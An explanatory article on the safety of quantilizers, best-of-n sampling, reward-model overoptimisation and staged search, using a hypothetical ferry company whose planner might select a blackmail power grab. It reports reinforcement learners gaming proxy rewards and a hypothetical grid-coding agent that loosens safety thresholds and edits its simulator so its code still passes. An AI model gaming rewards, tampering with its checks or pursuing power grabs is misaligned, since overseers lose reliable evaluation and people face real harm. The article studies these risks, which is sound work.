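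A prompt is also a form of selection. If a share $w$ of all human texts begins the way the prompt does, then conditioning on the prompt can make a plan up to $1/w$ times as likely as it is in human writing overall. A prompt that matches one text in 10,000 could therefore raise the probability of the blackmail plan from one in a million to one in a hundred, and a 1% quantilizer applied after that could pick the plan every time. Real prompts are usually far more specific than this, so a guarantee relative to human writing as a whole is almost worthless. The developer has to vouch for the model's distribution given the prompt, in each context where people use it.

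A commenter under Jermyn's post thought the statistical trade-off between selection and safety mattered less than the danger that the training distribution was never safe. The bound does assume that someone can show the base rate of harm is tiny, and no choice of $q$ makes up for a base rate of 1%. A model that imitates people imperfectly may also assign probability to plans that no person would write, which Michael Cohen and colleagues have examined. A very accurate model can have the opposite problem. If it is almost certain what a person would do, the top 1% of its distribution is that same action, so the quantilizer is safe but no better than imitation.

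### When many copies or many steps act together

The harm function $c(y)$ depends on one plan, but some harms depend on what many systems do at once. Suppose 1,000 investment funds use the same model, and each would sell all its shares on a given day with probability 1%. On average ten funds sell, and prices barely move. If 500 sold on the same day, the market would crash, but with independent choices the chance of that is practically zero. If every fund instead uses a 1% quantilizer with a scorer that ranks selling first, they all sell and the market is certain to crash. Each fund's probability of selling has risen 100-fold, which is within its cap. The bound still holds if all 1,000 choices are treated as a single joint action, but the cap on the increase in that action's probability is then a factor of $100^{1000}$.

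The same multiplication happens inside a single system that selects at every step of a long task. If it quantilizes each of $T$ steps separately, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

Even mild selection adds up quickly when applied at every step. Suppose the blackmail plan has 20 steps, such as befriending a board member, offering him a loan and keeping the paperwork, and that at each point a human planner would take that step half the time. The whole path then has a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A quantilizer with $q$ = 50% discards only the worse half of its options at each step. If the scorer favours the path every time, this doubles the probability of each step from one half to one, so the system follows the path to the end with certainty. Each step on its own would look ordinary to a reviewer.

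In another example, a trading program buys or sells one share each minute. A second machine records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the file as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under random trading, but the whole sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI.

The remedy is to quantilize the whole plan instead of its parts, which lowers performance somewhat. Suppose the company has to choose a fare and a timetable, and each gets a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it picks from the top eighth of options for each choice, the average total score is 1.875, and the pair's density ratio can reach 64. If it picks from the top eighth of pairs, the average total is 1.667 and the ratio stays at 8. Under a fixed cap on the whole plan's ratio, longer plans allow less selection at each step. A cap of 100 over 20 steps allows a factor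 of about 1.26 per step, so the system could discard only about the worst fifth of its options each time.

Selection at every step is acceptable if the steps are independent and the total harm is just the sum of the harm each step does on its own. The total expected harm is then at most $1/q$ times that of the reference distribution, however many steps there are. In tasks where early choices change the later situation, a designer can cap how much more often the system visits each situation than the reference behaviour would. If the number of situations and actions is finite and the harm comes from the situations themselves, an algorithm can find the best behaviour under this cap in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the blackmail plan does its harm through the combination of its steps, so assuming that harm adds up means assuming that such plans don't occur.

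### Seven bits of choice

A 1% quantilizer applies about 6.6 bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of $1/q$. One might therefore object that it amounts to a perfect optimiser that can output only a very short message. Suppose an optimiser can name a plan in $b$ bits, and the reference distribution favours plans with short descriptions. The best plan it can name then has a probability of roughly $2^{-b}$ or more, so a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below $2^{-b}$ does at least as well. Conversely, suppose random draws from the reference distribution are listed in a fixed order. A plan from the top $2^{-b}$ should appear within a few times $2^b$ draws, so an optimiser can match the quantilizer by giving that plan's position in the list, which takes about $b$ bits. Doubts about whether short outputs make a powerful optimiser safe would then apply to quantilizers too.

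The equivalence holds up to a constant number of extra bits, though the constant matters, because ten extra bits change $q$ by a factor of about a thousand. How worrying the equivalence is depends on what the short message can mean. If the possible messages are computer programs, a few bits might be enough to start something dangerous. One of Bensinger's commenters expected the shortest successful plans to be odd little programs much like this. If the message can only point to one of 128 plans drawn from a human-like prior, the optimiser is doing best-of-128, and the chance that the batch contains the blackmail plan is at most 128 in a million. MIRI similarly argues that an agent looking for any plan above some threshold might well delegate by building a maximiser, because maximisers are good at passing thresholds. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if that would be bizarre under its reference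 distribution.

The more serious difficulty is that the cap limits brilliant rare plans as much as bad ones. For the company that wants to be the world's only ferry operator within a year, an ordinary plan works once in ten million tries. A 1% quantilizer raises the chance of an ordinary plan that works to at most one in 100,000, and the chance of a power grab to at most one in 10,000. The company is fairly safe, mainly because its plans almost never work. To find an ordinary plan that works reliably, it would need about 23 bits of selection, and with that much selection the cap no longer limits the chance of a one-in-a-million power grab. This is why Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. He also doubts that it can compete, because each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples, and a developer might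 do better to train a larger model.

Jermyn's commenter replied that quantilizers were only supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never supposed to make such models safer. That is a fair defence, but it also shows how limited their use is. The commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, to avoid drawing many samples for each use. But if the developer then selects from the second model's outputs as well, the caps multiply, and two rounds at 1% can make a plan up to 10,000 times as likely.

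A quantilizer can be built without drawing samples, but the alternatives weaken the guarantee. When $1/q$ is too large for sampling, a developer could train the system against an opponent that bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the system or from the reference distribution. The system would learn to avoid actions that reveal their source. This would limit only the kinds of harm that the opponent can learn to recognise, whereas Taylor's bound covers all kinds.

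### Carey's experiments

LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. But Carey built some in 2019 using small neural networks, and tested them in three modified video games and simulations. In each, the system received a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley as fast as possible, the proxy was how far to the right the car was. In Hopper, where a simulated robot has to stay up and move forward, the proxy was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the in-game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

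Carey collected 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. He ranked whole episodes by the proxy, so the cap applied to each episode as a whole and did not compound from step to step. He then trained networks to imitate only the best-ranked half, quarter, tenth or hundredth, and compared them with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

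The reinforcement learners gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these learners in every task, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous.

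The pattern doesn't fit the theory very well either. Video Pinball was the only task where the hidden reward had an upper limit, and so the only one where the quantilizer had a guarantee, yet the best result came from Hopper. This may be partly because Carey's quantilizers were approximate. They relied on samples of human play instead of the full distribution, and a network trained on a few episodes copies them imperfectly. The top 1% of demonstrations was about four games in Video Pinball, compared with 38 episodes in Hopper. Hopper's proxy was also fairly useful among the human demonstrations, since the episodes that ranked highest on forward lean had above-average true reward too. The experiments tested whether mild selection avoids gaming a bad proxy, but not the $1/q$ bound on rare harm, because none of the three tasks contained a rare catastrophe.

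## Which rare plans does the scorer pick out?

A cap on selection limits how much likelier any plan can become, but the scorer determines which plans become likelier. No scorer measures exactly what the ferry company wants. A plan's score is its true value plus some error, so the top-scoring plan may be very good, very overrated, or a bit of both. A larger batch is more likely to contain a plan with a large error, so the winner's score exceeds its true value by more as $n$ grows. Researchers call it overoptimisation when extra selection lowers the true value. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

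### What a winning score is made of

Suppose the true values of the company's sampled plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an error independent of the value. The true value of the highest-scoring plan then depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

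If the error is light-tailed and follows the same bell curve as the value, each makes up half of a plan's score on average. The best of 1,000 plans then scores 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is value. With a noisier scorer, value makes up a smaller share of the score, but more samples still help.

Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. More than half of the errors are below 1.5, but one plan in 10,000 has an error above 100. The largest error in a batch of $n$ plans grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, while the best true value among a million plans is only about 4.9. The table gives the winner's average true value in both cases. The average for a single random plan is 0.

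| Samples drawn ($n$) | Winner's true value, light-tailed error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

With the heavy-tailed error, choosing from ten samples works better than taking one, because most errors are small, but choosing from a hundred works worse than choosing from ten. In a batch of a million, the highest-scoring plan typically has an error of about 1,200 and is no better than a plan picked at random.

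This scorer effectively picks at random, so the blackmail plan stays about as rare as it was before selection. Selection makes power grabs common only if they get high scores more often than other plans do, whether or not they deserve them.

### Measuring overoptimisation

True value is expensive to measure when people have to judge it, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They compared 90,000 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same prompt, and labelled the reply with the higher gold score as the better one. They used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy as the scorer and measured the winners' gold scores.

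The gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, the gain in gold score fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000 samples, where it still held. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only as the logarithm of $n$, the decline is slow. If the peak came at 100 samples, the formula would put the point of no gain at about 5 million, far beyond the tested range.

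If the value and the error were independent and both followed bell curves, the gold score could never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This matters for rare plans because the proxy is likely to have little or no data on them. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the more capable generator did not make things worse, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would notice.

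Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no simple formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest gain from best-of-n grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 8,192 samples, and values of $M$ from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The difference between the two fits was clearer with the larger proxies.

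Their theory gives an upper limit on the average gain over the original model:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, $K$ is the KL budget, and $p$, in this formula only, is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and, in this model, give no information about the others. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow as $\log(pM)$, so in best-of-n the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. But the theory assumes that true values are independent draws from a bell curve, which leaves out catastrophes. A developer who follows this rule protects the average reply but could still get a catastrophic one-in-a-million plan that the proxy ranks first.

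### High scores at almost no KL cost

Many developers penalize KL divergence to limit the effect of a proxy's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely. If scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget reaches the target on average.

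The proof works by moving a small amount of probability very far into the tail. With the heavy-tailed error above, one plan in $10^{12}$ has an error of more than a million. Suppose a policy produces such plans once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the original model. Its average score rises by more than 100, but its KL divergence is $10^{-4}\log 10^{8}$, or less than 0.002 nats. The other 9,999 in every 10,000 plans are as good as before, so the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimisation is only useless, not harmful. The policy makes the rare plans $10^8$ times likelier, which best-of-n could not do with fewer than $10^8$ samples.

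With light-tailed scores, a small KL budget allows only a small rise in the average score. If the value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, a scorer that counts only passengers overrates the blackmail plan because of the same step that makes the plan harmful.

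Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed on ordinary model output. When they searched directly for token sequences that the larger reward model overrates, the best one scored 2.2 against an average of 0.3. Its probability under the language model was about $e^{-1340}$, so no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. They still expect that later sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. A developer can rule out the effect by capping the score.

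### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft best-of-n reduces the damage by picking a plan at random, weighting each one by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is its score and a larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more equal. A more cautious method makes the weight proportional to the score itself. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a batch contains 999 ordinary plans that score 0.5 and a blackmail plan that scores 1. Best-of-1,000 picks the blackmail plan every time. Soft best-of-n with $\lambda$ = 0.1 gives it 148 times the weight of an ordinary plan and picks it 13% of the time. Proportional weighting gives it only twice the weight and picks it 0.2% of the time.

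The cautious method also gives up most of the benefit when the top-scoring plan really is the best one. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) therefore shift gradually between exponential and proportional weights, depending on each prompt's scores. Their method is cautious when many samples score close to the maximum and strongly favours the top scorers when high scores are rare. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n typically rose and then fell. It levelled off early with proportional weights, while the adaptive method reached a higher peak without the later fall.

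This rule may be counterproductive for rare, extreme plans. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for prompts where many answers score near the top, which differs from the heavy-tailed error that Kwa and colleagues study. If one blackmail plan outscores a thousand mediocre ones, high scores are rare, so the method selects hard and mostly loses the softening that might have kept that plan from winning. The limit of $np$ still holds.

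The verdict on best-of-n also depends on how performance is measured. Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that best-of-n is suboptimal for average true reward and that a version with proportional weights does better. Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n by win rate and reach a more favourable verdict. They measure the scorer's quality by how often it misjudges which of two typical replies is better. They also designed a variant whose performance provably does not decline as $n$ grows, and showed that the proportional method can do arbitrarily worse than this variant on win rate.

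Win rate doesn't reflect how bad a loss is, and this measure of scorer quality doesn't reflect how bad a ranking error is. Suppose a scorer ranks every ordinary plan correctly but wrongly puts a one-in-a-million blackmail plan first. It ranks only about two pairs of plans in a million incorrectly, so it does almost perfectly on this measure, yet best-of-a-million sampling with this scorer returns the blackmail plan 63% of the time.

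### Judging the text, the outcome or the side effects

A scorer that rates the text of a plan, such as a reward model trained on people's ratings, probably ranks open blackmail very low. It is more likely to miss blackmail that the wording hides. A plan to "build a close understanding with each member of the harbour board" may describe the same blackmail but read like good stakeholder management. Selecting on text therefore makes plain power grabs rarer and can make well-disguised ones more common. If one power grab in 100 is disguised well enough to score highly, any power grab that is selected will come from that 1%.

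Outcome scorers, such as the simulator that forecasts passenger numbers, rate a plan only by its results, so a power grab that works can win even when the forecast is accurate. A forecast can also be wrong in ways that favour tampering. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This raises its score but also increases the risk of a serious blackout.

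Scoring plans by their real results removes the forecasting error, but the company then has to carry out every plan it scores. If it draws the blackmail plan, it carries it out whether or not that plan scores highest, so the chance of harm is the chance of drawing the plan at all.

The company could also subtract a penalty for side effects, such as points off for every berth a rival loses. That would push the crudest version of the blackmail plan down the ranking. But if the penalty counts only cancelled contracts, it would miss a version in which the board lets rivals' contracts expire and quietly declines to renew them. Suppose the penalty catches nine power grabs in ten and the tenth still outscores every ordinary plan. The effective rate falls from one in a million to one in ten million, and the chance that best-of-a-million returns a power grab falls from 63% to about 10%. Drawing ten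 million samples brings it back to 63%, so the penalty offsets about 3.3 bits of selection. A stricter penalty would catch more power grabs, but it would also lower the scores of legitimate plans that affect many people, such as a merger or a new terminal.

### A theorem about outcome scorers

Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, unlike objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what people do. They ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about the true preferences $r^*$ before it is safe to let the agent maximise a proxy $\hat r$.

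They define catastrophe by two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. This is useless but harmless. The other is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximises an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. The theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

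$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true preferences. On the right, $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and the spread of the value from maximising the unrelated objective, and $D(a\|b)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The factor $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. If the designer names only one safe outcome, it will almost certainly be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify about $1/p_{\text{att}}$ safe outcomes.

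The result rests on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy in advance and never corrects it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum.
- True preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable.
- Learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since a person who objects to one blackmail plan will object to another. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes the bound if similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

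For the coding agent, they estimate that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which is out of reach. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the bound requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which a developer could collect. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. Bensinger makes a similar claim about plans, and the theorem takes it as an input.

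Best-of-n sampling from human-like plans also violates the assumption of a perfect maximiser. A ferry company that ranks 1,000 plans by forecast passengers applies about 10 bits of selection and never sees most of the plans a perfect maximiser would consider. Marklund and colleagues themselves prove that a limited amount of optimisation can beat the harmless baseline, even if the proxy carries very little information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but it gives no way to find them, and the gain could be tiny.

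### Sampling good plans or searching for the best one

Alignment researchers disagree about whether it matters how a system reaches a high score. One side holds that drawing from a generative model conditioned on success is a different thing from searching for the plan with the top score. A conditioned model proposes plans that people might write, while an unrestricted search finds whatever fools the scorer, perhaps plain nonsense. The other side thinks conditioning amounts to maximising with a cost for straying from the model, and offers a short derivation. Let $\pi$ be the reference distribution, $u(y)$ the score of output $y$, and $Q$ the new distribution. The $Q$ that maximises the average score minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ is

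$$Q(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{u(y)}$$

Conditioning on an event also multiplies $\pi(y)$ by a factor, which is 1 if the event holds for $y$ and 0 if it does not. The two seem closely related, though not identical, so worries about maximisers might carry over to conditioned models.

A counterexample uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. One method draws five essays and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other searches all possible 600-token texts for the best combination of sentiment and log probability. The first should produce a reasonable essay, while the second would probably repeat the word "good" 600 times.

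A perfect model of human language might not prevent this. Suppose, for illustration, that there are $2^{600}$ natural essays, each with a probability of about $2^{-600}$, while the repeated word has a probability of $2^{-100}$. Five samples will almost never include the repeated word, but it is $2^{500}$ times more likely than any single natural essay, so the search picks it.

The flaw in the supposed equivalence is that the KL penalty applies to a whole distribution, and not to one text at a time. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

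$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\big[\,u(y) + \log \pi(y) - \log Q(y)\,\big]$$

The last term is larger when probability is spread over many texts. A search for one best text puts all its probability on that text, so the term is zero and what remains is $u(y) + \log\pi(y)$, which the second method maximises. The derivation shows that conditioning solves a maximisation problem over distributions, as the two sides largely agreed, but not that a conditioned sample resembles the result of a search over texts.

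Best-of-n is close to conditioning when $n$ is small and moves towards search as $n$ grows. With five samples, the winner is an ordinary text that happens to be good. Reaching the repeated word would take around $2^{100}$ samples, so the prior makes such nonsense too rare to turn up at any feasible $n$. Blackmail can still turn up, because people write about it. Selecting plans for the ferry company's absurd goal was pure conditioning, and 91% of the plans that passed were power grabs.

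The two sides also differed over what happens when the condition is extremely improbable. One expected mostly failures and nonsense, because a very high score is more likely to be a mistake than a success. The other thought that a more capable system might find plans with large and reliable effects on the world. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a plan's true value and the scorer's error are independent, and the error has a much heavier tail than the value, raising the required score eventually gives plans no better than average. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the true value of the plans that pass rises without limit. So a more accurate scorer reduces the nonsense and makes it more likely that the plans it picks out, including any power grabs, would really work.

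## Do tree search and repeated refinement reach further than sampling?

Best-of-n draws every plan from the same distribution, so its chance of returning a plan with probability $p$ is at most $np$, or $n$ in a million for a one-in-a-million plan. People usually revise their best draft instead, then revise the result. A system that does the same draws its later plans from near its best earlier ones, so the $np$ limit no longer applies.

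### How selection compounds

Suppose the ferry company draws 100 plans and keeps the best one. About 1% of all plans score that high. The company then draws 100 variants from the part of the reference distribution that scores at least that high, and again keeps the best. About 1% of those variants score as high as the new best, so about one in 10,000 of all plans does. Each further round makes the best plan about 100 times rarer.

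| Rounds of 100 | Plans drawn | Level reached in stages | Level reached in one batch of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 in a million | 1 in 300 |
| 6 | 600 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in 600 |

Six rounds apply about 40 bits of selection. Independent draws would need about $10^{12}$ plans to get as far.

Statisticians call this procedure multilevel splitting, and use it to estimate the probabilities of rare events by multiplying together the shares of samples that pass each level. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties, estimating those shares efficiently and choosing the levels. The version above sets the levels from the samples. Au and Beck published it in 2001 as subset simulation, a way to estimate small failure probabilities. A planner uses the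 procedure to find a plan rather than a probability, so it keeps the last sample and acts on it.

If one plan in a million involves blackmail and these plans outscore all ordinary ones, 300 independent draws have a 0.03% chance of including a blackmail plan. Three rounds of ideal splitting, which also use 300 plans, have about a 78% chance of ending on one, and a fourth round makes this nearly certain.

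The count of 600 doesn't include the work of producing the variants. Drawing from scratch until 100 plans clear the second level would take about a million draws, which saves nothing over plain sampling. The usual method is to start from the survivor, make a small change, undo it if the score falls below the level, and repeat until the plan no longer resembles the survivor. If nine changes in ten fail and each variant needs ten successful changes, each variant takes 100 scorings and the six rounds take about 50,000, still a tiny fraction of $10^{12}$.

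A language model would more likely produce variants by rewriting the surviving plan when asked. Each rewrite is then drawn from the model's distribution given the parent plan, so a different bound applies. If $p_k$ is the chance that a single rewrite in round $k$ is a power grab, the chance of drawing at least one in six rounds of 100 rewrites is at most $100\,(p_1 + \dots + p_6)$ when the parents are fixed, and at most the average of this sum otherwise. If every parent is an ordinary timetable plan and $p_k$ stays at one in a million, this bound is 0.06%. But by the fifth round, the surviving plan might have the company lending money to members of the harbour board. If one in a hundred rewrites of that plan turned the loans into threats, 100 rewrites would include a power grab 63% of the time. A developer who had measured only plans written from scratch would have seen a rate of one in a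 million.

### When the rounds stop compounding

The gain of 100 per round requires a score that can grade unfinished or partly good plans and that rises as plans get closer to the target. The variants being scored must also really differ from each other.

If the scorer only reports success or failure, refinement can't move the company's plans gradually toward a worldwide monopoly within a year. All 100 plans in the first round fail, so the company keeps one at random, and the next round starts no closer to the goal. Six rounds of 100 plans therefore do at most about as well as 600 ordinary draws.

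A plan's score can also fall before it rises. Blackmail takes months of collecting material, which costs money and brings in no passengers. A half-finished blackmail plan therefore scores worse than a better timetable, so the first round discards it and later rounds improve timetables. One very large batch of finished plans would avoid this problem, because only complete plans are scored. Staged selection therefore favours power grabs that a planner can reach through small steps that each raise the forecast, such as signing long berth contracts, then buying up rivals' berths, then the loans, and it tends to miss those that look bad until they are complete.

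The variants aren't fresh when the model returns the survivor with a few words changed. If 100 rewrites explore no more than three independent plans would, each round after the first multiplies the rarity by three. Six rounds then reach about one plan in 24,000, which is rarer than a single batch of 600 would reach but far short of one in $10^{12}$.

### What a policy alone guarantees

Tree search breaks a plan into steps and decides which unfinished plan to extend next. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted an older search method by Leonid Levin to this setting. Their algorithm starts with a policy, which gives a probability to every possible next step, and a test that recognises a goal. Each unfinished plan is a node in the tree, with a depth $d$ (its number of steps) and a probability $\pi$ (the product of the probabilities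 of its steps). The algorithm always expands the node with the smallest $d/\pi$, which means that it lists that node's possible next steps. The number of expansions $N$ before it reaches a goal is then at most

$$N \;\le\; \min_{\text{goals}}\; \frac{d}{\pi}$$

To prove this, let $c$ be the value of $d/\pi$ at the first goal the search reaches. Every node expanded before it has $d/\pi \le c$, so each explored branch ends at a depth of at most $c\,\pi$. The number of expanded nodes is at most the sum of these depths, which is at most $c$ because the probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1.

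Without dividing by depth, a search that expands the most probable nodes first can fail to ever reach a goal. If one branch is an endless chain whose nodes all have probability 1/2, the search keeps following that chain and never tests a goal of probability 1/4.

Levin search is guaranteed to find any plan with a probability above zero if it runs long enough, so a low probability delays a plan without ruling it out. The delay is proportional to $1/\pi$, though, as it is with sampling. For the 20-step blackmail path, whose probability is $2^{-20}$, Levin search is guaranteed to find the plan within about 21 million expansions. Drawing whole 20-step plans until one matches takes about 21 million steps on average. If every choice in the tree is 50/50, Levin search needs only about 2 million expansions, because it never expands the same node twice. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023)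 shows that little further improvement is possible, with a lower bound for such a tree of about 999,000 expansions out of 1,048,575 nodes.

Sampling is far better than Levin search when many paths lead to a goal. If half of all 20-step paths succeed, random sampling takes at most 40 steps on average, but Levin search goes through about a million nodes before it finds a successful path, because each one is no more probable than any other path. The same problem arises in language, since a blackmail plan can be worded in countless ways and a search over single words would treat each wording as a separate, extremely improbable path. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) instead applies Levin search to whole intermediate thoughts that a language model proposes, with the same bound.

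Orseau and colleagues tested Levin search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One sequence of moves drawn from a trained neural network solved about 67% of the levels, and 200 sequences solved 88%. Levin search with the same network solved all of them. With a policy that treated every move as equally likely, and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, it solved only 9%, so much of its success depended on the learned policy. Some of the gain came from skipping positions that the search had already reached by a better route, which is hard to do with plans written in prose. Mixing 1% of random moves into the policy also cut the total search from 6.6 million expansions to 5.0 million, because the network had given almost no probability to some moves that hard levels required. Developers can therefore deliberately weaken the protection that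 a low prior gives against extreme plans, simply to make the search more reliable.

### What signs of progress add

Policy-guided search becomes much faster when there are signs of progress along the way. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree of 100 yes-or-no choices in which only one of the $2^{100}$ paths succeeds. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes are marked as clues, but only one leads to the solution. Plain Levin search needs at least $2^{99}$ steps in the worst case. Finding all the clues and then searching below each takes about $1001 \times 2^{51}$ steps, over 500 billion times fewer than $2^{100}$.

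Their algorithm effectively starts a new search at every node and divides its effort according to how promising each node looks. If plain Levin search takes $T$ steps, the best case with $q$ well-placed restarts is of the order of

$$q\,T^{1/q}$$

With $T = 10^{12}$ and $q = 6$ this is 600, by the same calculation as for six rounds of splitting. If the ferry simulator showed an improvement after every fifth step of the 20-step blackmail path, the search would take roughly 128 steps instead of a million.

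No algorithm can do much better than this. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis prove that if there are $q$ clues, and the solution lies at a random place up to $a$ steps below one of them, every search needs at least $(q+1)\,2^{a-1}$ steps on average. This minimum grows exponentially with the distance between clues but only in proportion to their number. A rare plan is therefore hard to find if it contains one long stretch without visible progress, even if the rest of it is easy. Misleading clues can also slow other methods much more. A search that spends most of its time below the first high reward it finds can take doubly exponential time to recover if that reward is misleading.

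Scoring unfinished outputs can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary selection without making the selection stronger. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate the quality of the finished output at each intermediate stage and reject unpromising candidates early. On a two-dimensional toy problem, this matched best-of-n with a seventh of the queries to the original model. On a language model that builds its text over many passes, it used 20 to 40% fewer queries. The target distribution is the same exponential reweighting that soft best-of-n approaches, and because the rewards are bounded, the density ratio between the target and the original model is too. Selecting in stages exceeds that bound only when every stage can also select strongly.

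### Evolving programs with a language model

The best-known systems that combine a language model with repeated selection are used to search for computer programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) kept a population of short programs, asked a language model for variations on the better ones, ran and scored the results, and used the best in the next round. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns how large a set of points can be with no three on a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models.

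AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. It also uses stronger models, gives them more context, and can take hours on each evaluation, so the drop in samples can't be attributed to staging alone. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system keeps its variants diverse, so that one early winner does not crowd out everything else. It can keep several separate populations, called islands, or store the best program of each type (long or short, simple or complex).

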